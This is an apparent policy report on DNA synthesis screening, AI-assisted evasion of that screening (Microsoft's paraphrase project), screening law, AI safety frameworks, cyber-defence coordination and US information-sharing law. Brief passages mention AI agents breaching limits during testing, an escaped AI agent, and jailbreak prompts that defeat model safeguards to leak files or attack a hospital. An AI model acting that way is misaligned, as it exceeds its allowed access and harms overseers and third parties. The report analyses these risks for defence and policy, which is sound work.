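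Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but these do not specify which stretches of DNA are dangerous. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, therefore maintains a shared sequence database. In 2025 it set up a separate group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should catch.

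Most flagged orders are innocent, even when the software is good. Suppose DNA makers receive 100,000 orders, of which 5 are harmful, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It will flag about 1,000 innocent orders, so even if it catches all 5 harmful ones, only about one flagged order in 200 is harmful. Reviewing the flagged orders at an hour each would take one employee about half a year, and the employee might well stop looking carefully after the first few hundred harmless ones.

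Checking the customer makes flagged orders easier to review. If those checks quickly clear 95% of 1,000 innocent orders, 50 remain alongside the 5 harmful ones, and a reviewer has time to spend a day on each. A company could instead make its screening software less sensitive, but then it might miss some of the harmful orders.

Each supplier also sees only its own orders. A customer's purchases from several suppliers may look harmless to each one and be suspicious only in combination. A supplier can't fix this by improving its own software, because the missing information is in other suppliers' records.

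### Microsoft's private warning

Screening software is one part of biological defence that can be patched. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of a known toxin on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. When the two men worked with the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies to test existing screening systems, the systems let the altered versions through.

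Horvitz and Wittmann's work had now created an information hazard. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that when they took a paper about the work to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably did not want to distribute it. But the makers of screening software had to know about the weakness to fix it.

After consulting Microsoft's security staff, the group adopted a model from cybersecurity, the computer emergency response team, which warns the people who can repair a flaw before anyone else. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked whom they could safely tell. The group decided to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, reasoning that such people were already close enough to the problem. Competing software makers, DNA companies and a university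 researcher then worked together on the repair in confidence.

The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Before the repair, some screening tools could not reliably detect the altered proteins. Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work according to computer predictions. Nobody made the toxins to test whether they worked, which would have created the danger the project was trying to prevent. Later laboratory experiments with harmless proteins suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to change a protein beyond recognition and still keep it working.

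The first technical report dates from 27 October 2023, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page on the work, and the paper appeared in *Science* about 23 months later. A software maintainer usually gets 90 days before a flaw is disclosed. The longer embargo seems reasonable, because nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness and the group needed time to decide what it could publish. It would have been much harder to defend if criminals had already found the weakness.

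The team published its general findings but withheld the details most useful to an attacker. Researchers who want the data can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based body that considers who is applying. This lets other scientists check the work, which complete secrecy would have prevented. It also lets IBBIS decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, much as AI developers do when they choose who gets early access to a model.

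*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test, in which the software saw only short pieces of the altered sequences. Two of the four repaired tools handled these pieces well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved. Wittmann and colleagues still expect this kind of screening to weaken as AI design tools get better, because it depends on a dangerous sequence resembling one already known.

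*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that software should predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such tool is ready for everyday use, and it may be impossible to tell what very short pieces do from their sequence alone. The software would then need to consider the customer and their other orders.

AI developers could also make designs from their tools easier to recognise. Google DeepMind has built SynthID Bio, an early system that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing how they work. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, presents it as a way to give DNA makers more confidence in what they ship. A DNA maker could use the mark to identify where a design came from, but could infer little from a missing mark, since an attacker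 can choose a design tool that doesn't add one.

The Microsoft case is probably the best example so far of coordination between an AI company and DNA synthesis companies. It went well partly because only a few organisations produce the main screening tools, so a small group could fix most of them without telling many people. The fixes don't help with DNA synthesis companies that have no screening software.

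### Sharing data on suspicious customers

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed suspicious ordering patterns spread across several suppliers. It asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene government and industry to develop a way for DNA synthesis companies to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. If one company refused an order because the customer's laboratory did not exist, the next company that customer approached would know about the refusal.

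False alarms complicate this kind of sharing. In the example above, a company that shared the name behind every flagged order would put about 1,000 innocent orders on the list for every 5 harmful ones. If it shared only the cases it could not clear, the list would contain about 50 innocent orders and the same 5 harmful ones. Even then, some of the customers behind those 50 orders could be refused by every seller and never learn why. A fair system would need to delete old entries and let customers challenge theirs. It could also reveal less, for instance by letting a company check whether anyone else has refused a particular customer without seeing the whole list.

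So far the US government has done more to collect reports itself than to help companies share them. Under a policy issued in November 2026, screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The FBI could then notice the same name in reports from three companies, which no single company could do. But if "flagged" includes everything the software picks out, the FBI will receive about 1,000 reports on innocent orders for every 100,000 orders placed. It would also have to warn the other suppliers quickly, or they might ship the DNA while investigators were still comparing names.

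Records of DNA orders help when nobody notices a suspicious pattern in time. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping in the United States. FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, notes in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA companies also signed it. The signatories argue that records let investigators connect orders that would not raise concern individually, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it can be traced. AI companies give up little by supporting rules for another industry. The DNA companies' support is better evidence that the rules are workable, although those that already screen would also benefit if their cheaper competitors had to do the same.

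### Screening rules in the United States, the UK and the EU

US guidance on nucleic acid screening dates from 2010 and was voluntary at first. A framework issued in 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, which left the rules uncertain for well over a year, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

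NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements, which come fully into force in October 2027:

- Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length with software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, and keep records for at least eight years.
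- New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- An institution can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Under the old framework, DNA suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now test both the suppliers and their software, including with mock attacks. This should give suppliers a reason to install software fixes like the one Microsoft organised.

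The policy's main weakness is that it works only through federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that does not screen orders. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone for simplicity, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier, requires the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year, and authorises NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Both chambers have bipartisan bills. One from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all companies selling to US customers to screen, with audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

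Britain published its own voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in its biotechnology bill (ARI, 2026). EU legislation could bind suppliers regardless of who funds the research, which the American policy can't do, but the European Parliament and the member states must first approve the bill. New Zealand has also been working on rules.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but a small company that sells only in its own region would lose no sales by ignoring the rules.

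### Cost, privacy and suppliers outside the system

Screening costs money, so companies that skip it can charge less, and the new US policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with them. A rule for the whole US market would remove this disadvantage at home, so industry has good reason to support one. The software need not be expensive. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that also runs on benchtop machines. The cost of human review is harder to reduce, because someone still has to investigate the 1,000 innocent orders.

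The policy also burdens people outside the companies. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects it to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*. If NIST falls behind, suppliers' certification and researchers' DNA orders could be delayed.

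DNA orders can also reveal what a company is working on before it has applied for a patent. The free system's designers try to prevent this by checking orders without exposing their contents. This protects confidential sequences fairly well, but customer checks need real names and institutions, and a system for finding patterns across suppliers has to link those identities. A reasonable compromise would let software compare orders in protected form and reveal a customer's identity only when several warning signs appear together.

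Suppliers that do not screen orders are the hardest problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set goals for 2030 that include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of harmful orders, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the checks altogether by ordering from them.

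For this reason, Monrad and his colleagues also want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with certification, because federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers they may use, and a list of certified suppliers also reveals which ones are not certified. Attackers would still be a little unsure, since some uncertified suppliers may screen anyway. A law requiring every supplier to screen would mostly remove the conflict, at least within one country.

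Another gap is that the new policy covers only newly sold machines, not those already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in the same Chinese account. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines. James Diggans, who leads biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the industry consortium, favours several layers of control, including having equipment makers screen their customers (AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025)). That screening works for the original sale but not when a laboratory later resells the machine.

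Gronvall also notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any. She considers screening necessary but would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and they still work if an attacker has evaded every supplier's screening. They take years to build, so health agencies have to start well before AI developers or DNA makers have a specific threat to report.

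## Exchanging good practice and putting it to use

DNA screening in the United States took 16 years to move from voluntary guidance to rules backed by independent testing. Many safety practices begin in a similar way. One organisation finds something that works, and somebody publishes advice based on it. A standards body may then turn the advice into a specification precise enough to test against, and a government may make it compulsory. Few practices reach the last stage, and some skip an earlier one.

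### Four stages, from one company's practice to law

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber risk, which led it to restrict GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a good threshold as an if-then rule, in which a given test result requires safeguards of a given strength.

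Suppose a developer decides that any model able to take over a simulated company network in half its attempts will go only to vetted customers. While this is just the company's own practice, the safety team can replace the test within a week if it proves too easy. But a manager impatient to release a model can change the rule just as quickly, and nobody outside the company would know.

Publication makes such changes visible and lets other companies copy them. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which contain their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, AISI and the evaluator METR then each described what the frameworks had in common. General guidance like this is less precise because it has to suit companies with different models and tests. For example, specific wording such as "half its attempts on this network" becomes something like "test for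 serious cyber capabilities".

A technical standard would restore the precision by specifying the network, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on. Without these details, two companies with identically worded promises could act on them at very different times. Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed the developer's threshold on AISI's easier range in April 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed below it on the harder range, Zero Energy, two months later.

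Standards for managing AI risk are at an early stage and may not keep pace with AI progress. AISI expected models to keep failing the Zero Energy test for much longer than they did, so a standard that took three years to agree could specify a test that every new model passes. Biological thresholds are even harder to standardise because a realistic laboratory trial needs dozens of people and several weeks.

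California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise little, since a developer that says it "may consider" restricting a model has committed to almost nothing it could violate. The EU's code of practice partly avoids this problem by setting criteria that a framework has to meet, but a regulator then has to keep those criteria up to date.

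### Who exchanges what

Developers compare tests and safeguards mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have written shared guidance and test data for ambiguous prompts. Little of this is useful to an infrastructure operator such as a hospital. Operators get most of their advice from government agencies and from one another.

An ISAC can provide practical help as well as warnings. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic and hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with a bigger one. Denise Anderson of Health-ISAC recalled at a conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that other members of the financial industry's ISAC sent staff to help the small bank restart. She also said that banks were at first reluctant to put their names to what they shared, but that members contributed more once they could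 see who was contributing.

AI could weaken that trust. Pam Lindemoen, security chief of the retail and hospitality ISAC, worried at the same event that automated analysis would obscure where intelligence came from. Members who can't trace a warning to its source have less reason to act on it. She had not seen a product on the market that people trusted for this work.

Most ISACs serve one industry, but industries depend on each other, and a bank's good practice may not help it through a week-long power cut. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to work on such dependencies. According to CyberMaterial, they acted partly because the federal government had cut CISA's staff and abolished a council through which officials and operators coordinated. The group plans to study technologies that many industries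 rely on, such as GPS and undersea cables, and to write procedures for emergencies that hit several industries at once. It is looking for members with resources to contribute, so small utilities will probably read its papers but have little influence over them.

### What joint exercises have revealed

Practising a written procedure can reveal problems that aren't obvious on paper. In June 2024, CISA brought together federal officials, AI companies and security firms for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls it the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on a critical AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. The exercise also helped them work out whom to contact in the other organisations.

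CISA drafted a playbook and tested it in a second exercise that added operators who were putting AI into their own systems, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* explains. This gave developers, agencies and operators a chance to find problems before CISA published the final version in January 2025. It is a good example of turning experience into guidance, but both scenarios concerned incidents involving an AI system. An attacker who uses AI to break into a water company's ordinary computers presents a different problem, because the company may never have dealt with the developer that can see the attacker's requests.

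Cyber Storm, CISA's national exercise, comes closer to that problem. According to CISA, the ninth exercise, in 2024, simulated a coordinated attack on critical infrastructure and involved more than 2,200 people from 300 organisations, including nine partner countries. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) found that "established relationships are key to effective coordination", even in a highly automated field. If so, a contact list isn't enough, and the recent staff cuts at CISA did damage that new software can't repair. CISA planned a tenth exercise for autumn 2026, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December.

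Other recent exercises have each left out either AI developers or infrastructure operators. The US Army invited 14 security executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon in April 2026 (U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026)), but it named no power or water companies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, held a classified exercise in which about 200 people from 70 organisations, including pipeline, electricity and rail companies, worked through a long cyber conflict. SANS, a security training company, says the exercise highlighted how industries depend on one another, but does not mention any AI developers in its description.

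*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. Officials can learn from this what their government would have to decide, but companies were not there to show what they could deliver.

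It is hard to tell whether any of these exercises made the participants better prepared. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu proposes shared criteria for judging them, because a completed security assessment does not show that defences and procedures will work together. One useful criterion would be the time a warning takes to get from a developer to the smallest operator in the exercise. If CISA forwards the warning three hours after the developer sends it, but a clinic's part-time technician doesn't read it for another two days, speeding up CISA would barely help.

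An exercise should also test who is in charge. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber points out that CISA coordinates the national response but has no clear authority to direct other agencies. He recommends a physical operations centre where the agencies can work together, since a large attack could disrupt the networks they would otherwise rely on.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

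Most good practice among AI developers depends on promises that no one can enforce. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They searched what each company had made public by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what each indicator described.

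The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so this result would be alarming if the scores reflected what the companies actually do.

The scores may not reflect what companies actually do, because a company scores zero when it publishes nothing, and there are good reasons to keep quiet about security. The four of the 30 indicators that deal with information sharing have the same problem. Two cover whether the company shares information with other companies and with governments, and two cover a forum for doing so. A developer that warned its rivals about a new jailbreak every week, but never said so publicly, would get no credit for the warnings. Wang and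 colleagues acknowledge that companies may not be free to disclose what they have shared.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership probably helps with the two indicators about a forum, but these are worth less than 7 percentage points. The members are also mostly large companies that can afford big safety teams, so the result doesn't show that joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises. A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed what a company did, since it might have run a reward scheme for finding flaws anyway.

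Wang and colleagues measured whether companies kept their promises. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues measured how much companies promise by grading the twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the strongest commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

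| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is measured against nuclear power. The combined score is more informative, because a company could triple the median score by making only commitments that competitors have already made. The gap is largest in governance. Other industries offer plenty of examples there, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

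Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear explanation. Several companies judge their own risks partly by comparison with competitors. If each developer may drop a safeguard once a rival releases a similar model without it, one careless release could lower standards at all the others. However, the grades apply to documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

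Much has changed since these studies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, so the members would probably score better on information sharing today. California and the EU can now enforce their own rules. The breaches by AI agents being tested also gave a rare look at actual practice. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, which neither scoring method could have predicted.

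### Why advice stops at the operator's door

In the summer of 2026, Iranian hackers attacked water systems in 12 US states. Federal agencies responded with guidance that included disconnecting control equipment from the internet where feasible and using better passwords. This advice is sensible and not new, but about 80% of American water systems lack basic security, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky.

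Of the roughly 50,000 water systems counted, 45,000 serve 3,300 people or fewer. In a town that size, the person responsible for following the guidance may also repair the pumps and read the meters. That person might not know which equipment is connected to the internet, particularly if a contractor installed it.

Larger operators have security staff but often can't stop their machines. The small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps may work for years without a break, and installing a patch can mean shutting down part of a plant. If a plant stops for maintenance every three months, a new patch waits about six weeks on average. Attackers are much faster. CyberScoop's *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), by Rob Smith, cites CrowdStrike data showing that, for flaws with a published demonstration, 88% of the exploitation observed in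 the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the demonstration.

The usual answer is a compensating control, which protects a machine while the flaw remains. A utility might close the connection an attacker would use to reach a faulty controller. It first has to find out what else uses that connection, because engineers may rely on it to adjust a pump from home and would otherwise have to drive to the site, even at night.

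Operators also depend on vendors. A rural hospital usually can't rewrite the software in a medical scanner, and may lose the manufacturer's support if it changes the settings or cuts off the connection used for servicing. Advice to "patch promptly" therefore applies mainly to the manufacturer. The hospital can ask about security when it buys the next scanner, but that may be ten years away.

A legal requirement alone would not solve this. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to use existing rules to strengthen water companies' cybersecurity, but dropped the effort after industry opposition and legal challenges. The agency can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, but many of the smallest systems fall outside its authority. Even if an inspector identified their weaknesses, these systems would have nobody to fix them.

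A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set stricter standards for some water systems than for others and provide $600 million a year. Divided equally, that is about $12,000 per system, far too little to hire a technician. Ten neighbouring utilities could perhaps share one with $120,000, which is a good argument for spending the money on regional teams. A pilot in Texas already sends private security companies to find and fix weaknesses in water systems for free. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky consider the pilot well intentioned but too limited to deal with the underlying causes.

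Some information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) have lost funding and now charge membership fees, which are most likely to deter the operators that most need the centers' help. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, one bill introduced in June 2026 would restore the Multi-State ISAC, and another would extend cybersecurity grants to state and local governments until 2035.

### The open letter of August 2026

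The open letter that technology and security companies published on 27 August was partly an attempt to close this gap. It had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by 1 September, including large buyers of security products, such as Mastercard and Visa, as well as sellers. The full text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains separate requests to four groups.

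| Group | Main requests | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat security as urgently as a serious incident; fix the worst weaknesses first; use compensating controls where patching would disrupt essential services | The deadline |
| Security companies and their partners | Offer AI defences that operators can use, with practical help; share tested procedures | The price, and how many operators they will help |
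| Governments | Pay for defence of essential services; widen access to advanced models; impose costs on attackers | The budget |
| AI developers | Provide access, training and "significant funding"; make AI agents traceable | The amount |

The request for practical help is sensible, since a small operator can do little with another document. The signatories also recognised that some systems can't be patched. But Smith's main criticism is fair. The initiative has no deadlines, sums of money or measurable targets, so nobody can ever say that it has failed. He adds that several signatories warn customers of AI attacks while selling them AI defences, although he thinks the warning is correct and made in good faith.

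The one usable standard Smith finds in the text is that security companies should track how many organisations they protect, how long it takes to contain an attack, and whether repairs hold. He suggests that customers ask for these figures when they renew a contract, along with what the promised help would cost for a 200-bed rural hospital and how many hospitals have already enrolled. A large bank could probably get answers, but a village water company has little bargaining power and would depend on the bank publishing what it learns.

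Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, points out that the EU already requires companies to do the kind of reporting the signatories want. This helps keep authorities informed, but it does not give small utilities the staff they need to prevent attacks.

Following the recommendations that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments could improve the letter. They want commitments to be precise, suited to the company making them, and open to public checking, for example through a report after six months. The letter's signatories did address different groups separately, and each could still publish its figures for the three measures at the end of February 2027, six months after signing.

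### What followed the letter

Within a week, on 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion of support for organisations with few security resources, including water and electricity companies, local governments and community banks. OpenAI wants them to use it within six months, starting in the United States. This answers part of Smith's criticism, at least for one signatory.

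The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the support consists of credits, access and training, not cash. Subsidised access probably costs OpenAI less than its stated value, and it may create future customers. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, with its "Critical" rating, on the same day. The help can still be useful. After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical assistance. It reports that teams used the support to find and fix flaws while the water kept running.

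For small operators, the training matters more than the credits. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only to people with the support to use it, and its pilot with the Multi-State ISAC offers both to public bodies and water systems. OpenAI has not said how many defenders the first group includes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. A second meeting of utility companies drew participants from 40 states, but together they serve more than half the US population, which means many of them must be large.

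Under a later, longer agreement, verified federal, state, local and tribal government bodies can use Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier of defensive access, at half the standard commercial price from October 2026 until the end of 2028, with training included (OpenAI). Many small water systems belong to a town or county and may qualify. They would still need someone with time to take the training and a way to install the fixes without interrupting the water supply.

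## Legal protection and trust between companies and government

The investigator who closed the hospital attackers' accounts would probably have to ask a company lawyer before warning anyone. A customer could sue the developer for disclosing private conversations, and a regulator could treat the warning as an admission that the model's safeguards had failed. Competitors who share information about customers risk an antitrust case. A journalist could obtain the warning through a public-records request, and it might reveal trade secrets about how the company monitors its users. In the United States, the 2015 sharing act addresses all five risks, but only for information about cyber threats, and Congress has let it lapse twice since September 2025.

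### What the act protects

The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), indicators include software flaws, methods of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused, as well as addresses and file fingerprints. A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system.

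| Fear | What the act provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss cases over sharing or receiving indicators | The company has to follow the act's rules; anything for the federal government must go through a set process |
| Regulators | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | They may use it to shape general cybersecurity rules |
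| Antitrust law | Companies may exchange indicators and help one another against cyber threats | No cover for boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanging customer lists or competitive plans |
| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information | A criminal prosecution can still require disclosure |
| Loss of trade secrets | Telling the government does not waive legal protection, and a company can mark information as proprietary | Rivals can still learn from what a company sends them |

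Companies fear lawsuits under the Wiretap Act, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws, according to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law*. These laws restrict who may intercept or disclose private communications. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss such cases promptly if the company followed CISA 2015.

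The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. A company may share information only for a cybersecurity purpose and must keep it secure. Before sharing, it must remove anything it knows to be personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Recipients must respect the sender's lawful limits, so a Traffic Light label may have some legal force when a company shares under the act.

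For AI developers, the antitrust limits could matter more. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves boycotts and exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans under ordinary antitrust law. Two developers can safely exchange the address of a criminal's server, but if they exchange the names on every account they have closed, a court might treat this as sharing a customer list. It might also treat an agreement not to serve those people again as a boycott. It is safer for each company to receive the warning and decide for itself whether to serve them. An agreement to hold back dangerous models until defenders have prepared would be riskier still, because release dates are competitive plans.

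The act doesn't override contracts either. A security firm that finds a flaw while working for a client under a confidentiality agreement can't assume it may tell others.

The act also gives companies only limited protection from regulators. If another law requires a company to report the same incident, the company must still do so, and the regulator can act on that report. The act does not bind foreign regulators. If OpenAI reported an escaped AI agent, the act would limit how American regulators used the report, but the European Commission could still demand the same facts under the EU's AI Act.

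Under the EU's NIS2 directive, notifying an authority of an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability. In Britain, companies that share information with the NCSC face little risk that a records request will make it public, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence service that freedom of information law does not cover.

### Four things a developer might want to share

The address of the criminals' server helps to identify a cyberattack and relates directly to the threat, so the developer doesn't have to remove it as personal information. The developer can send it to another company, or to CISA by email, web form or automated feed, and keep all five protections.

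An unpatched flaw also counts as an indicator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that the act does not explicitly cover the technology that runs physical equipment. However, the act's definition of an information system includes industrial control systems, so a flaw in a water company's pump controller should qualify.

If the developer sends the flaw to Gold Eagle, it is unclear whether the report goes through the process the act requires for protection from lawsuits. The act protects a company that shares with the federal government only if it uses the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, with narrow exceptions such as a bank telling its own regulator about a threat. However, Homeland Security leads Gold Eagle jointly with the Treasury and the Pentagon, and reports enter through VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon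 runs and CISA sponsors.

The protection may still apply, for two reasons. CISA is part of Homeland Security, so VINCE could count as part of the department's process. Carnegie Mellon is also a non-federal body, and companies can share with such bodies by any route. But a company that emails the flaw straight to a Treasury official has a much weaker claim to protection. The U.S. Code lets the President designate a second agency's process after giving Congress 30 days' notice, which would remove the doubt for the Treasury, but the act bars him from designating the Pentagon's.

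A method of defeating a model's safeguards is harder to classify. The act covers methods of defeating a "security control", which it defines as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. On a plain reading, a prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's files qualifies. A prompt that gets a model to attack a hospital probably does too, because the safeguard protects the hospital's computers. But a safeguard that stops a model from helping with a biological virus protects people, not computers, so a prompt that defeats it is probably outside the act. The act also excludes anything that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which is all that some jailbreaks do.

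The act almost certainly does not cover a finding that a model has a dangerous biological capability, because such a finding describes no threat to a computer system. The developer would have to depend on confidentiality agreements and the ordinary exceptions in records and antitrust law. So would DNA makers that want to tell one another about suspicious customers. Oddly, the act protects cyber indicators, such as a stolen password, and lets agencies use them to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but it does not protect a test result showing that a model could help with such an attack.

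People who work on the act disagree about how much it needs updating for AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the act should also mention things like distillation attacks. Lawfare (2025) preferred a simple renewal without new definitions.

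*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, draws on research literature, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), they saw uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and thought AI-specific threats were difficult to report under a law older than generative AI. Long-term liability protection is among GAO's 16 policy options. These findings are useful evidence of what experts believe, but they don't show how many warnings companies have withheld.

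Daniel's proposal to renew the act as it stands for a medium term, and to update it during that time, makes sense. But adding AI definitions would still not extend the act to biological findings, because the whole act is about protecting computers. Biological findings probably need a law of their own.

### Lapses and short extensions

In 2015, Congress gave the act an end date because of worries about its powers. Since that date passed, temporary funding bills have extended it.

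| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the bill that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap bill |

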